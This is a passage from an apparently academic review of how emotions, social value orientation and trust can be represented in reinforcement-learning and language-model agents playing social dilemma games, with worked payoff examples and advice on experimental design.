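Negative emotions have different causes and can have opposite effects on behaviour. The table lists the results in humans and a possible way to represent each emotion in an agent. "Fear" here means the emotion, not the payoff difference P − S.

| Emotion | Typical cause | Effect in experiments | Possible place in an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Having harmed someone or broken a rule | More cooperation from selfish people in several studies, but no overall effect in a later one | Penalty for exploiting a cooperator |
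| Anger | Unfair treatment | More rejection of unfair offers | Reward for making an unfair partner worse off |
| Fear | A threat | Less cooperation from prosocial people | Lower forecast of the partner's cooperation, or more weight on the worst outcome |
| Sadness | A loss, often outside the game | More giving in some dictator games, and more rejection of unfair offers | No agreed place |

*Exploring the impact of positive and negative emotions on cooperative behaviour* (Kjell and Thompson, 2013) summarises the experiments that provide most of the evidence on guilt. Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au had people play 40 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, write about a guilty memory or an ordinary day, then play 40 more. Guilt increased cooperation among people who had been uncooperative, but only for about ten rounds. Two later studies, using a one-shot game in which players gave each other coins,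 also found that guilt increased cooperation among selfish people. In one, shame had no such effect, and in the other, fear made prosocial people cooperate less.

Kjell and Thompson did not replicate the effect of guilt. Their 95 students wrote about a guilty memory, a joyful memory or an ordinary day, then played ten rounds against a program that used tit-for-tat. Neither guilt nor joy significantly changed total cooperation, but social value orientation (SVO) did. There were signs of an effect in the first round, and with only about 30 people per group, the study could not reliably detect a small effect. Its students were also new to the game and may have spent the early rounds experimenting, whereas Ketelaar and Au's had already played 40 rounds.

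Negative emotion does not always promote cooperation in ultimatum games. In one pair of experiments, with 151 participants, people rejected 48% of unfair offers after looking at a neutral face and 51–53% after looking at a disgusted, sad, fearful or angry one. By Thielmann and colleagues' scoring, these emotions made people slightly less prosocial. But in a follow-up study by Forgas and Tan, sad proposers offered more, though they may have done so out of pessimism, to avoid rejection, rather than out of generosity.

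### Instructions to feel and lasting sensitivity

Relying on emotion is different from being in a particular mood. In *Inducing Cooperation with Emotion*, Gärtner, Tinghög and Västfjäll (2020) told some of their 1,828 Swedish participants to decide with their hearts, told others to decide with their brains, and gave the rest neither instruction. Across six decisions, including a Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game and gifts to charity, the average share of cooperative choices was 69% in the emotion group, 59% in the reason group and 66% in the group given neither instruction.

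Most of the gap therefore came from reasoning, which reduced cooperation. The three-point increase from emotion could be due to chance, and it appeared only among people who normally prefer to deliberate. Gärtner and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found intuition affected cooperation only when it was prompted by direct instructions like theirs. Such instructions may hint at how others will play, although they also changed choices when nobody else had a move. For an agent, the closest counterpart would be less planning before each move, not a worse mood.

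Lasting affect can also mean how easily a person feels an emotion in a given situation. Tarditi, Hahnel and colleagues (2018), in *Affective Dilemmas*, asked students questions such as how often they felt ashamed of wasting energy. The students then played 45 rounds with a shared pool of points whose decline the experimenters secretly controlled. When the game had players take points from the pool, students who scored high on the questions cut back more as it shrank. Their scores made no difference in a version where players gave points back.

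A second experiment induced guilt or pride in 88 students before they played. Among high scorers, guilt reduced how much people took and pride increased how much they gave back. The predicted effects did not appear across the whole sample, and each combination of emotion and game had only about 22 people, so these results need replication. They do suggest a useful design for agents, in which an event in the game triggers a brief emotional signal, such as guilt, and a permanent trait sets how strong that signal is.

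### Emotions computed from appraisals

A designer can give a language-model agent a mood by describing it in the instructions, but has to define the mood with a formula for a learning agent. One approach starts from appraisals, which are judgements about what an event means for someone's goals, such as whether it was unfair and who caused it. After each move, the agent calculates its appraisals, converts them into a number representing an emotion, and adds that number to its reward.

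In *Emotional Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Spatial Social Dilemmas* (2015), Chao Yu and colleagues used emotions as intrinsic rewards for agents playing social dilemma games with their neighbours on a network. The agents reached high levels of cooperation under some conditions, depending on the shape of the network and how much the agents differed from each other.

The standard Prisoner's Dilemma shows how such a reward could work for guilt. Defecting always lowers the partner's payoff by three points. Suppose an agent feels guilty only if its partner cooperated, and loses k points of reward for each point of harm it caused. Exploiting a cooperator is then worth 4 − 3k instead of 4. If k is above 1/3, that is less than the 3 points for mutual cooperation, so greed disappears. Fear of exploitation, P − S, remains at one point, so the game becomes a Stag Hunt. With k at 2/3, the agent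 cooperates if it thinks its partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate.

Guilt changes this agent's behaviour if it would otherwise exploit its partner, but has little effect if it would cooperate anyway, just as guilt mainly affected selfish people in the earlier studies. But the agent can't reproduce the effect of writing about an unrelated guilty memory, because only its own moves in the game trigger the penalty. It more closely matches a second experiment by Ketelaar and Au, in which people who felt guilty about their behaviour in a game cooperated more a week later.

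Appraised guilt also differs from the guilt in Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents, which respond to being ahead whatever the reason. An experimenter could tell the two apart by giving each agent a lead through luck alone. The inequity-averse agent would lose reward, while the agent with appraised guilt would lose none because it had harmed nobody.

Anger needs a different rule. Suppose the same agent, with k at 2/3, thinks its partner is 70% likely to cooperate. Cooperating is worth 2.1 and defecting 1.7, so the agent cooperates. Now suppose the partner exploits it, and anger adds 0.2 points of reward for every point the agent takes from the partner. The value of defecting rises to 2.3, and the agent retaliates. This may deter exploitation, but two angry agents can also get stuck retaliating against each other. A single "negative emotion" setting that strengthened guilt and anger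 together would push the agent towards both cooperation and retaliation.

We can reasonably say that such a reward functions as guilt if it follows harm the agent caused and makes the agent less likely to repeat it. This is a narrower claim than saying the agent has a mood, since the signal has one specific cause and doesn't affect other decisions. It is also easier to test, but a builder should still run Hughes and colleagues' control with a delayed reward.

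### Mood as a running average of surprises

Mood can instead represent whether things have recently gone better or worse than expected. After each reward, the agent calculates the surprise δ, which is the reward it received minus the reward it expected. It then moves its mood m a fraction η of the way towards that surprise:

m ← m + η(δ − m)

The mood m changes how the agent values later rewards, for example by making a reward r count as r + m when the agent updates its value estimates. This fits Forgas's description of a mood quite well, because m has no single cause, affects every decision and fades gradually. If η is 0.1 and no further surprises occur, m halves in about seven steps.

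This rule does not involve other people, so its effect on cooperation depends on what the agent was already doing. The table shows an agent that considers only the current reward and moves its estimates halfway towards what it experiences. Just before the move shown, it unexpectedly loses 30 points for reasons unrelated to the game, which puts its mood at −3.

| Game and partner | Estimates before | Move and reward | How the reward feels | Estimates after | Next choice |
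|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, partner always defects | Cooperate 0, defect 1 | Defect, 1 | −2 | Cooperate 0, defect −0.5 | Cooperate |
| Stag Hunt, partner always cooperates | Cooperate 4, defect 3 | Cooperate, 4 | 1 | Cooperate 2.5, defect 3 | Defect |

The same bad mood leads to cooperation in one game and defection in the other because it makes the agent's usual action disappointing. A good mood makes the agent more attached to whatever it already does. A researcher studying a population of habitual defectors might therefore see bad moods increase cooperation and wrongly conclude that the agents had reproduced Tan and Forgas's result.

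A single mood variable can't explain why guilt made selfish people more cooperative while fear made prosocial people less so. It would produce both changes whenever things went badly, whereas guilt and fear each had their own effect.

The rule can support a claim about how recent fortune affects learning, but not one about generosity. To test the claim about learning, a builder could give both people and agents an unexpected gain or loss before a game and compare how long the effect lasts in each. Existing experiments give only a rough guide to η. Pérez-Dueñas and colleagues' pictures still had an effect after four decisions, while any effect of Kjell and Thompson's essays had disappeared after the first round.

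### Agents that act in character

Affect control theory, from sociology, treats emotion as a guide to socially expected behaviour. People who share a culture tend to have similar feelings about roles and actions. Researchers measure these feelings on three scales from −4.3 to 4.3: evaluation (good or bad), potency (powerful or weak) and activity (lively or quiet). For example, "friend" scores 2.8 for evaluation and "scrooge" scores −2.2.

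Jung and Hoey (2017) built agents on this theory in *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each agent has one probability distribution over these scores for itself and another for its opponent. A formula that researchers fitted to people's ratings predicts how an event changes impressions of everyone involved. For example, a friend who abandons another friend no longer seems much like a friend. The deflection is the squared distance between the usual scores and the new impressions, and the theory predicts that people act to keep it small.

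The agent chooses its move in three steps:

1. It updates its beliefs about who it and its opponent are, based on what each has done.
2. It looks ahead through possible sequences of moves, paying more attention to those with low deflection.
3. It picks the move that promises the most reward among the possibilities it has explored.

Jung and Hoey put 169 agents on a network for 60 rounds. In each round, an agent chose one move for all its neighbours, treating them as a single average opponent. The team ran each combination of three networks and three sets of payoffs 20 times and checked the results against patterns from experiments with people. They also compared two sets of emotional scores. The default set used ordinary words such as "flatter" for cooperating and "abandon" for defecting, while the survey set came from people who had played the Prisoner's Dilemma.

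| Pattern in people | Default scores | Survey scores |
|---|---|---|
| The network makes little difference to cooperation | No significant difference in 96% of rounds | No significant difference in 91% of rounds |
| Cooperation falls over about 20 rounds, then levels off | No | No |
| People who cooperate more earn less | In all settings | In 74% of settings |
| People are more likely to cooperate if they did so last time | In all settings | In 4% of settings |
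| People are more likely to cooperate if their neighbours did | In 22% of settings | In 44% of settings |
| Most people mix their moves, and few always do the same thing | In all settings with no planning time | Never |

Jung and Hoey conclude that their agents reproduce four of five human patterns, counting the two kinds of dependence on earlier moves as one. Agents that imitated their neighbours reproduced only that combined pattern. Jung and Hoey's agents therefore did better than imitation, but this is weak evidence that emotion matters, because much simpler agents could do nearly as well.

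If half the agents cooperated at random 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, ignoring everyone else, the network would make no difference and the more cooperative agents would earn less. Across the population, cooperation would follow 68% of cooperative moves and 32% of defections. In one setting with the default scores, the corresponding figures for Jung and Hoey's agents were 69% and 31%. A wider spread of fixed cooperation rates could also reproduce the mix of player types.

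Random agents would fail on the two patterns that require a change in behaviour, the early fall in cooperation and the response to neighbours. Jung and Hoey's agents also do poorly on these two. Although the survey scores came from people who had played this game, they did worse overall than the default scores. Jung and Hoey suggest this is because the survey ratings of cooperating and defecting differed less than the ratings of the default words, which makes deflection a weaker guide.

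The effect of planning time is more promising. In one setting with the survey scores, cooperation fell from 69% with no planning time to 63% with one second and 49% with ten. With more time, the agent explores more options that are out of character but have higher payoffs. Gärtner and colleagues' participants likewise cooperated less when told to rely on reason. The two manipulations are not equivalent, but researchers could test whether the similarity holds, for example by limiting how long people have to decide in the same game.

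These agents model how a person's role and reputation influence their choices, which is closer to identity than to mood. To show that emotion matters in them, a researcher could make all of an agent's neighbours start defecting halfway through a game. An agent with fixed habits would carry on as before, while one that uses affect should come to see its neighbours as scrooges and change its behaviour about as quickly as people do. Jung and Hoey's agents revise these impressions slowly by default, and the team suggests speeding this up.

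## Giving these traits to language-model agents

A language model's training text probably includes a great deal about these traits and games, such as tests of social value orientation (SVO), strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma and reports of how sad people behave in dictator games. A designer can give the model a trait in one sentence, without changing a reward function or a learning rule. Designers can therefore produce human-looking behaviour easily, but it is hard to say what that behaviour is evidence of.

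| Route | What the designer changes | What else could produce a match with people |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | The text the model reads before it plays | Obedience to the instruction, or recall of published results |
| Fine-tuning | The model's weights, by rewarding or demonstrating certain choices | A habit tied to the training game or its wording |
| Activation steering | The model's internal activity while it produces an answer | A general disturbance, or an internal echo of the prompts used to find the direction |

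### Persona prompts

Changing one word in a persona can change how much a language model gives away. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, divide 100 units of money in a dictator game. It gave away an average of 22.1% as a "selfish decision maker", 49.1% as a "generous" one and 46.4% with no persona. People give about 28%, so the selfish persona brought the model closer to average human behaviour. The generous persona had almost no effect because the model was already near an even split. A designer who tried only that persona might wrongly conclude that the trait makes no difference.

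*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of SVO prompts. It uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing to "take" or "pass". Taking ends the game and gives the taker three-quarters of a pot. Passing makes the pot grow and hands the decision to the partner. If nobody takes within six moves, both players get nothing in one version (164 human participants) and equal shares in the other (162).

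The team tested eight models with their reasoning modes off: GPT-5.1, three sizes of GPT-5.4, two of Qwen3.5, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 4. Each prompt contained one participant's six choices on the slider test, the resulting score and label, and an instruction to act accordingly. The team repeated this for 56 profiles and weighted the results by how common each profile was among the participants.

The profiles made the models behave more like people. The average error in the probability of taking at each move fell from 0.32 to 0.24 in the version that ends with nothing, and from 0.46 to 0.28 in the version that ends with equal shares. The errors were still large. In the first version, an agent that tossed a coin at every move matched people better than all the models except Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4 Mini. GPT-5.4 Mini also had the best match in the second version, although it passed a comprehension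 test on the rules less than 23% of the time, so a good match to average behaviour does not prove that a model understood the game.

The pattern across moves is more informative. Suppose a player uses the weighted SVO formula and expects the partner to take at the next opportunity. The payoffs determine how high the player's angle must be for passing to be better:

| Move | Payoffs if the player takes (own, partner's) | Payoffs if the partner takes next (own, partner's) | Passing is better above |
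|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 10 | 20, 60 | 11° |
| 2 | 60, 20 | 30, 90 | 23° |
| 3 | 90, 30 | 40, 120 | 29° |
| 4 | 120, 40 | 50, 150 | 32° |
| 5 | 150, 50 | 60, 180 | 35° |

The formula predicts less taking at higher angles and more taking as the game goes on. The models mostly showed both patterns, with exceptions at the fourth move and, in the equal-shares version, the sixth. On the last move of the other version, passing leaves both players with nothing, so kind and selfish players alike should take. The models took more than 80% of the time there whatever their profile, so they had not simply learned to associate "prosocial" with "pass".

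Even so, the experiment does not test the psychological hypothesis that people cooperate because they value others' outcomes. The prompt told the models how prosocial they were and instructed them to behave that way. A model trained on text saying that prosocial people cooperate would cooperate when told to be prosocial, even if that claim about people were false. Saponara and colleagues are suitably modest in concluding that the prompts are useful for simulating people because models can translate a profile into choices without needing stable preferences of their own.

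A harder test would keep the six slider choices but drop the score, the label and the instruction to act accordingly. Researchers could also pair one person's choices with another person's label to see which the model follows.

The same objection applies to *Port of Mars*, a game of trading and shared upkeep. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), each player received a definition of SVO and an SVO angle. Players with selfish angles were far more likely than prosocial ones to ask for more than they offered, which is close to the behaviour prescribed by the definition.

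### Questionnaires without a persona

Saponara and colleagues also gave the models the slider test without a profile, to measure their default SVO. The scores depended on the wording. GPT-5.4 scored as self-interested when it chose for itself and prosocial when it predicted what a participant would choose. Reversing the order of the options lowered scores on average but raised GPT-5.4's.

The scores also had no detectable relationship with how the models played the centipede game. A designer who wants an individualist agent therefore can't find one by giving several models the slider test and picking the lowest scorer. This result agrees with Meyer and colleagues' finding that response habits account for most of the differences between models on personality questionnaires.

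### Fine-tuning on social rewards

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the trait no longer has to appear in the prompt. The main line of work began with simpler agents. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defined moral rewards for agents that learn a table of action values in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt:

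- **Utilitarian:** the sum of both players' payoffs.
- **Deontological:** a penalty for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round.
- **Equality:** a reward that is highest when both players earn the same.
- **Kindness:** a fixed reward for cooperating.

The kindness reward is given for cooperating, so the agent's cooperation doesn't test whether kindness leads to cooperation. The equality reward is the same for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so it gives an agent no reason to prefer mutual cooperation.

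In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) then used the first two rewards to fine-tune Gemma2-2b-it, a language model with about two billion parameters. The model played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, either against tit-for-tat or against another learning model. To discourage recall, they left the game's name out of the prompt and labelled the moves "action1" and "action2".

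The model trained on its own payoff learned to defect against tit-for-tat. A selfish player with a discount factor above 1/3 does better by cooperating with tit-for-tat, so the training seems to have taught the model to value little beyond the current round. The utilitarian model learned to cooperate, and the deontological one almost never defected against a cooperator. The prompt asked for the highest possible score in points and did not mention morality, so these models were not cooperating to follow a persona.

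The team then tested the models on four other games, with new names for the moves. The deontological model followed its norm in all of them. The utilitarian model cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs, even in a game where the highest total requires defecting.

The training game explains this failure. The utilitarian reward is the two players' total payoff, which matches the weighted SVO formula at 45° apart from its scale. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, this total is 6 if both players cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating always adds two points, so a model can earn the full reward by always cooperating, without using the payoffs. A designer who wants the model to learn to maximise the total should train it on several games, including some where cooperating lowers the total.

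*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar to prove that the values generalise. Two further results from Tennant and colleagues support this objection. When they swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the model's behaviour changed, because the model had attached a meaning to each name. The model also tended to repeat its trained pattern on unrelated prompts that used the same names but contained no payoffs.

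Another approach is to show the model worked examples instead of rewarding its moves. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) calculated the best choices for a selfish player and for a moral one, who also considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of choices and the reasoning behind them.

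They then had the models set prices as one of two competing sellers. When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, the unmodified GPT-4o set the highest prices and the moral version the lowest. So the moral version had not simply learned to cooperate with whoever it was playing. But it may not have learned its intended rule either, which was to consider what would happen if both players did the same. If only the two sellers count, that rule favours high prices, because both would earn more. The model may have applied a broader idea of fairness that included customers.

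### Steering internal activity

Zhang and colleagues used their one-word prompts to look for how Llama represents generosity. They compared the model's internal activity under the generous and selfish prompts using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity into simpler features. They used 655 of these features to calculate a direction from selfish to generous, then shifted the model's activity along this direction while it answered a neutral prompt.

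The steering also changed the model's behaviour in games that were not used to find the direction. As first player in a trust game, the model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when steered towards generosity and 2.8% when steered towards selfishness. Contributions in a public goods game moved the same way. Answers to three number puzzles hardly changed, so the steering was not just raising every number the model produced.

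It is less clear whether the direction represents SVO. In the ultimatum game, steering towards generosity also raised the lowest offer the model would accept. In people, SVO has almost no relationship with how responders behave. A preference for equal splits explains the result better than concern for others does, because refusing a low offer leaves both players with nothing. The trust game result is also ambiguous, because an investor may send more out of generosity or because it expects more back. Asking the steered model how much it expects back would help to separate these explanations.

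Steering removes the instruction from the prompt, but the steering direction still comes from comparing two instructions, so it may reproduce the internal effect of having read the word "generous". Researchers could check this by deriving a direction from choices the model made without a persona and testing whether it has the same effects. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) also applies steering to strategic games.

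### Trust games

The amount a player sends in a trust game reflects more than trust, so Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked models for a forecast instead in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*. Each prompt described five past transactions in which a second player had received tripled money and returned some of it. The model predicted what fraction the next second player would return. The researchers simulated five new transactions at that rate, put them in the next prompt, and repeated the process for 30 rounds. Because each prompt contains only five transactions, the influence of the starting point fades and the forecasts settle around the model's default estimate.

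They tested 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026, with 270 such chains for each. In human experiments, second players return 37% on average. GPT-4.1's forecasts came closest to the human distribution, while the newer GPT-5.2's forecasts were lower. Forecasts from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had two separate peaks, consistent with two kinds of player.

This method measures something close to dispositional trust. But the human figures come from a well-known meta-analysis published in 2011, so GPT-4.1 may have learned them from text. Yan and colleagues also checked the forecasts only against what GPT-4.1 returned as second player. The forecasts predicted those returns slightly better than the human distribution did, with a typical error of 0.119 compared with 0.127. A more direct test of trust would check whether models that forecast higher returns also send more as first player.

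GPT-4.1's forecasts also depended on the sender's warmth and competence. The predicted return was about 18% for a cold and incompetent sender, 20% for a competent but cold one, 35% for a warm but incompetent one and 45% for one who was both warm and competent. Psychologists have likewise found that warmth matters more than competence when people judge each other. The forecasts may reflect a stereotype in the model's training data, and the team did not compare them with how people treat the same senders.

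Results from actual play vary between models and generations. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) compared ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard with people and found that the models' opening moves in a one-shot game resembled people's. In a repeated game, only Claude without a persona opened as people did, by sending over 60%. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) reports a "collapse" of trust in newer GPT models. A designer who upgrades an agent's underlying model therefore has to measure its trust again.

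### Emotions before a game

The simplest way to give a language model a mood is to tell it that it is sad, but the model could then reproduce a published result by recalling it. This is a particular problem with Tan and Forgas's *When happiness makes us selfish, but sadness makes us fair*, because a model could learn the finding from the title alone. Since the human evidence is mixed, such a model might match the title better than it matches people.

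*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) uses a method closer to human mood experiments. The model describes, in about 100 words, an imagined scenario that would cause a given emotion, and a second model rates the description's emotional content. The description then becomes part of the conversation before the first model starts a gambling task. But the request still names the emotion, and the gambling task involves no cooperation.

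Steering targets an emotion without naming it. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) derives steering directions for six emotions from descriptions of real events and applies them to 23 small models in seven types of game, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the trust game. It measures how far choices moved, as a share of the possible range, and how far they moved in the direction human studies predict.

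When the models reasoned step by step, emotional steering moved their choices by 13–39% of the range on average, depending on the model, but the average movement in the human direction never exceeded about 7%. In all 23 models, steering in a random direction changed choices slightly more than emotional steering did. Most of the change therefore seems to come from disturbing the model rather than from emotion. Unlike random steering, emotional steering had a small tendency to move choices in the human direction, though some models, such as the Gemma 3 family, showed almost none.

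Step-by-step reasoning increased the overall shift in 18 of the 23 models. Lin and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives an early bias more chances to build up.

Research at Anthropic gives some reason to keep looking for emotion-like states in larger models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) suggests that training a model to act as a human-like character may lead it to develop mechanisms that emulate parts of human psychology.

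*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports an effect of the partner's emotion rather than the agent's own. Models cooperated more in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when the partner displayed positive emotion. One model treated a partner's regret as a sign that the partner might cooperate next time. The result belongs under trust because the model was making a prediction about its partner.

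### Recall, wording and variety

Removing a game's name does not stop models from recalling it. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), researchers disguised the Prisoner's Dilemma as an everyday situation, and the models still produced strategies from game theory. It works better to change the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong, as the utilitarian model's failure shows.

New human experiments are also useful, because models can't have memorised results that didn't exist when they were trained. Saponara and colleagues used little-studied versions of the centipede game and human results that appeared only in 2026. People responded to the difference between the two endings, but most of the models, run without profiles, hardly did.

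Simulated people also vary too little. Without profiles, many of the models in that study made nearly the same choice every time. *Value Portrait* (2025) found that most of 44 models had similar values, scoring high on benevolence and low on power. Running the same model more times does not solve this. *Outraged AI* (2025), a study of emotion and the punishment of unfairness, compared 1,017 people with 4,068 agents, but those agents came from only four models. Human SVO profiles add variety, but the designer has to supply it from human data.

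Training a model on human choices is a more thorough remedy. Lu and colleagues describe Centaur, which other researchers fine-tuned on a large body of data from psychological experiments to predict what people do. They also cite Gao and colleagues, who found that neither elaborate prompts nor light fine-tuning produced human-like play in a simple game about requesting money. Even a model that predicts people well may not contain a separate part for each trait, so a designer would still have to test whether changing its SVO alone has the right effects.

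### Uneven coverage of the four variables

SVO has the best evidence of the four, because researchers have combined a human test with human play and have also tried fine-tuning and steering. Trust comes second. There is good human data for comparison, but few tests separate a model's forecast from its generosity. Work on affect has produced large but unreliable effects.

Consideration of future consequences (CFC) appears to be the least studied of these traits. The closest studies concern discounting. Zhu and colleagues, for example, stated a discount factor in the prompt. Lu and colleagues cite two studies, neither of which measures CFC. In one, models' choices between earlier and later rewards did not resemble people's, and in the other, estimated preferences changed with the framing. A direct test could follow Saponara and colleagues' method by giving a model one person's answers to the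 CFC questionnaire, without a label, and comparing the model's harvesting in a commons dilemma with that person's.

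## Testing whether a mapping holds

A mapping predicts a pattern. Changing the chosen part of an agent should affect cooperation wherever the psychological variable affects it in people, and should make no difference elsewhere. A builder can test this in six steps:

1. State the human finding, with its direction and the conditions that strengthen or weaken it.
2. Build one environment that lets the variable show and one that does not, and keep them alike in every other way.
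3. Change only the chosen part of the agent. The network, the learning rule and the length of training stay the same.
4. Write down the expected result in each environment, including how small a difference counts as no effect.
5. Fix the number of training runs, the measure of cooperation and the result that would refute the mapping.
6. Run the experiment, and compare the agents with people if they are supposed to be models of people.

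Without the second environment, any change that makes an agent more cooperative in general would pass.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends starting with a diagnostic environment, one simple enough that the experimenter is confident of the outcome. A one-shot matrix game can serve as one. If the agent's choices differ from what the payoffs imply, the program probably has a bug. Passing is only weak evidence that the mapping holds, because the agent's design nearly guarantees that it will pass. An environment where the agent has to learn how to behave is a stronger test.

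### A worked example: trust with and without fear

In Parks and Hulbert's experiments, dispositional trust mattered only when the game contained fear. Suppose a builder represents this trust as p, a selfish agent's initial estimate of the probability that a stranger will cooperate. The main test uses the Stag Hunt because p can change this agent's choice there but not in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Raising S, the payoff for cooperating when the other player defects, from 0 to 2 removes the fear while leaving the other payoffs unchanged.

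Chicken is unsuitable as the comparison, even though it has greed but no fear, because trust has the opposite effect there. A player who expects cooperation gains by exploiting it. The table shows what to expect from an agent that chooses somewhat randomly, cooperating with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ᴰ), where D is the number of points it expects to gain by cooperating instead of defecting.

| Game | R, S, T, P | Greed | Fear | Cooperation at p = 0.2 | Cooperation at p = 0.8 |
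|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 4, 0, 3, 1 | −1 | 1 | 35% | 65% |
| Stag Hunt without fear | 4, 2, 3, 1 | −1 | −1 | 73% | 73% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 0, 4, 1 | 1 | 1 | 27% | 27% |
| Chicken | 3, 1, 4, 0 | 1 | −1 | 65% | 35% |

For a selfish agent, trust should increase cooperation only where there is fear and no greed. Chicken is a useful extra check because a setting that just made the agent nicer would increase cooperation there too. Parks and Hulbert's games also contained greed, so the agent would need some concern for others to reproduce their result in such games.

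For the learning version, the builder can use the games in which Madhushani and colleagues' agents collect green items to cooperate and red ones to defect. Swapping the payoffs turns one game into another, while the map and the skills stay the same. Collecting green items is also no harder than collecting red ones. The experiment could then run as follows:

- **Training:** Each agent learns with scripted partners whose chance of cooperating varies from 0 to 100%. It receives the correct chance as p at the start of each episode, so it learns from experience how to use a forecast. The episode ends after one meeting, which rules out retaliation.
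- **Test:** The experimenter stops the learning and sets p to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The agent can't observe its partner before they meet, so no evidence can replace the forecast.
- **Runs:** There are 30 training runs for each game, or 120 in all. Each starts from a different random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Every trained agent plays 1,000 episodes at each value of p, on the same maps.
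- **Measure:** An agent cooperates if it meets its partner carrying more green items than red. The experimenter also records how many items it collects, to check that p does not affect its competence.
- **Prediction:** Raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 increases cooperation by at least 20 percentage points in the Stag Hunt and reduces it by at least 20 in Chicken. In the other two games, the 95% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −10 and +10 points.

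The limits of ±10 points are necessary because a difference may fail to reach statistical significance only because there were too few runs. If the change varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, 30 runs give an interval of about ±3.7 points around the average. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval is about ±7.5 points, and the builder should train more agents.

The mapping would be refuted if cooperation in the Stag Hunt did not increase with p. It would also be refuted if cooperation clearly increased with p in the version without fear or in Chicken, which would suggest that p works as a general inclination to cooperate. If agents in the version without fear cooperate almost 100% of the time at every p, that game is uninformative, because cooperation has no room to rise. The builder could then make the payoff differences smaller.

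A longer version could have the agent meet the same partner repeatedly, to see how long the starting forecast matters. Duncan and colleagues report that people's initial biases weaken more with consistently fair or unfair partners than with partners who reciprocate at random. In *The Joint Effect and Mechanism of Facial Trustworthiness and Social Value Orientation*, first impressions from a partner's face continued to influence what people learned. If the agent's starting forecast stopped mattering after two or three meetings, it would match that result poorly.

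### How many training runs

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* warns that five runs are almost never enough for strong claims, and that even 30 can be too few when results are very uneven. In one example, about 5% of deep Q-network (DQN) agents fail badly at a simple navigation task. Ten runs would miss these failures about 60% of the time, making the method look more reliable than it is. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose the number of runs based on the size of the difference the experimenter wants to detect.

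Pairing makes each run more informative. In the trust experiment, the same trained agent plays at every value of p, so differences between agents cancel out. If each condition needs its own trained agents, the experimenter can seed the agent and the environment separately, so that agents in both conditions face the same sequence of maps.

### Errors that can look like success

Cooperating and defecting are rarely equally easy to learn. This is why larger networks led to more defection in one of Leibo and colleagues' games and less in the other. A difference in learning difficulty may explain an effect that shrinks with longer training or changes direction with the size of the network. One check is to reward each behaviour directly and compare how long agents take to learn it. Another is to repeat the experiment in a game where the other behaviour is harder to learn.

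Builders can also produce a false effect by tuning. Suppose a parameter has no effect, but the builder tries 20 combinations of learning rate, network size and other settings, and tests for an effect under each at the 5% significance level. If the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one gives a significant result. Such an effect usually shrinks or disappears with new seeds. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) recommends tuning on several seeds and evaluating on separate ones. Builders should also choose settings by how well the agents learn, not by whether the predicted pattern appears, and tune every condition equally.

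Group reward can hide who cooperates. If one agent in a group of five earns 96 points and the others earn 1 each, the average is 20 but the median is 1. McKee and colleagues' altruistic populations were unequal in this way. A large gap between the average and the median reveals the problem, and measuring each agent's own behaviour avoids it.

Agents that train together are not independent. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared people and agents in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if players clean a river. The 120 people played in groups of five, sometimes anonymously and sometimes with distinct colours and a display of everyone's contributions. The agents received an added reward for keeping up with the group's average contribution. Both people and agents cleaned more when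 they were identifiable.

For the agents, the team trained one population of 120 in each condition, then divided each population into 24 groups for testing. These groups shared a training history. If one population had happened to discover cleaning early, all 24 of its groups would have benefited. When the correlation between groups from the same population is ρ, n groups are worth only

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

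independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, 24 groups are worth about two. The way to find out is to train several populations in each condition and see how much they differ.

The effect of anonymity on these agents was also largely built into their design, because their added reward depended on information that the anonymous condition scrambled. Both people and agents took turns cleaning the river rather than dividing it into territories. This result is more informative because the reward encouraged equal contributions, which either arrangement could have produced.

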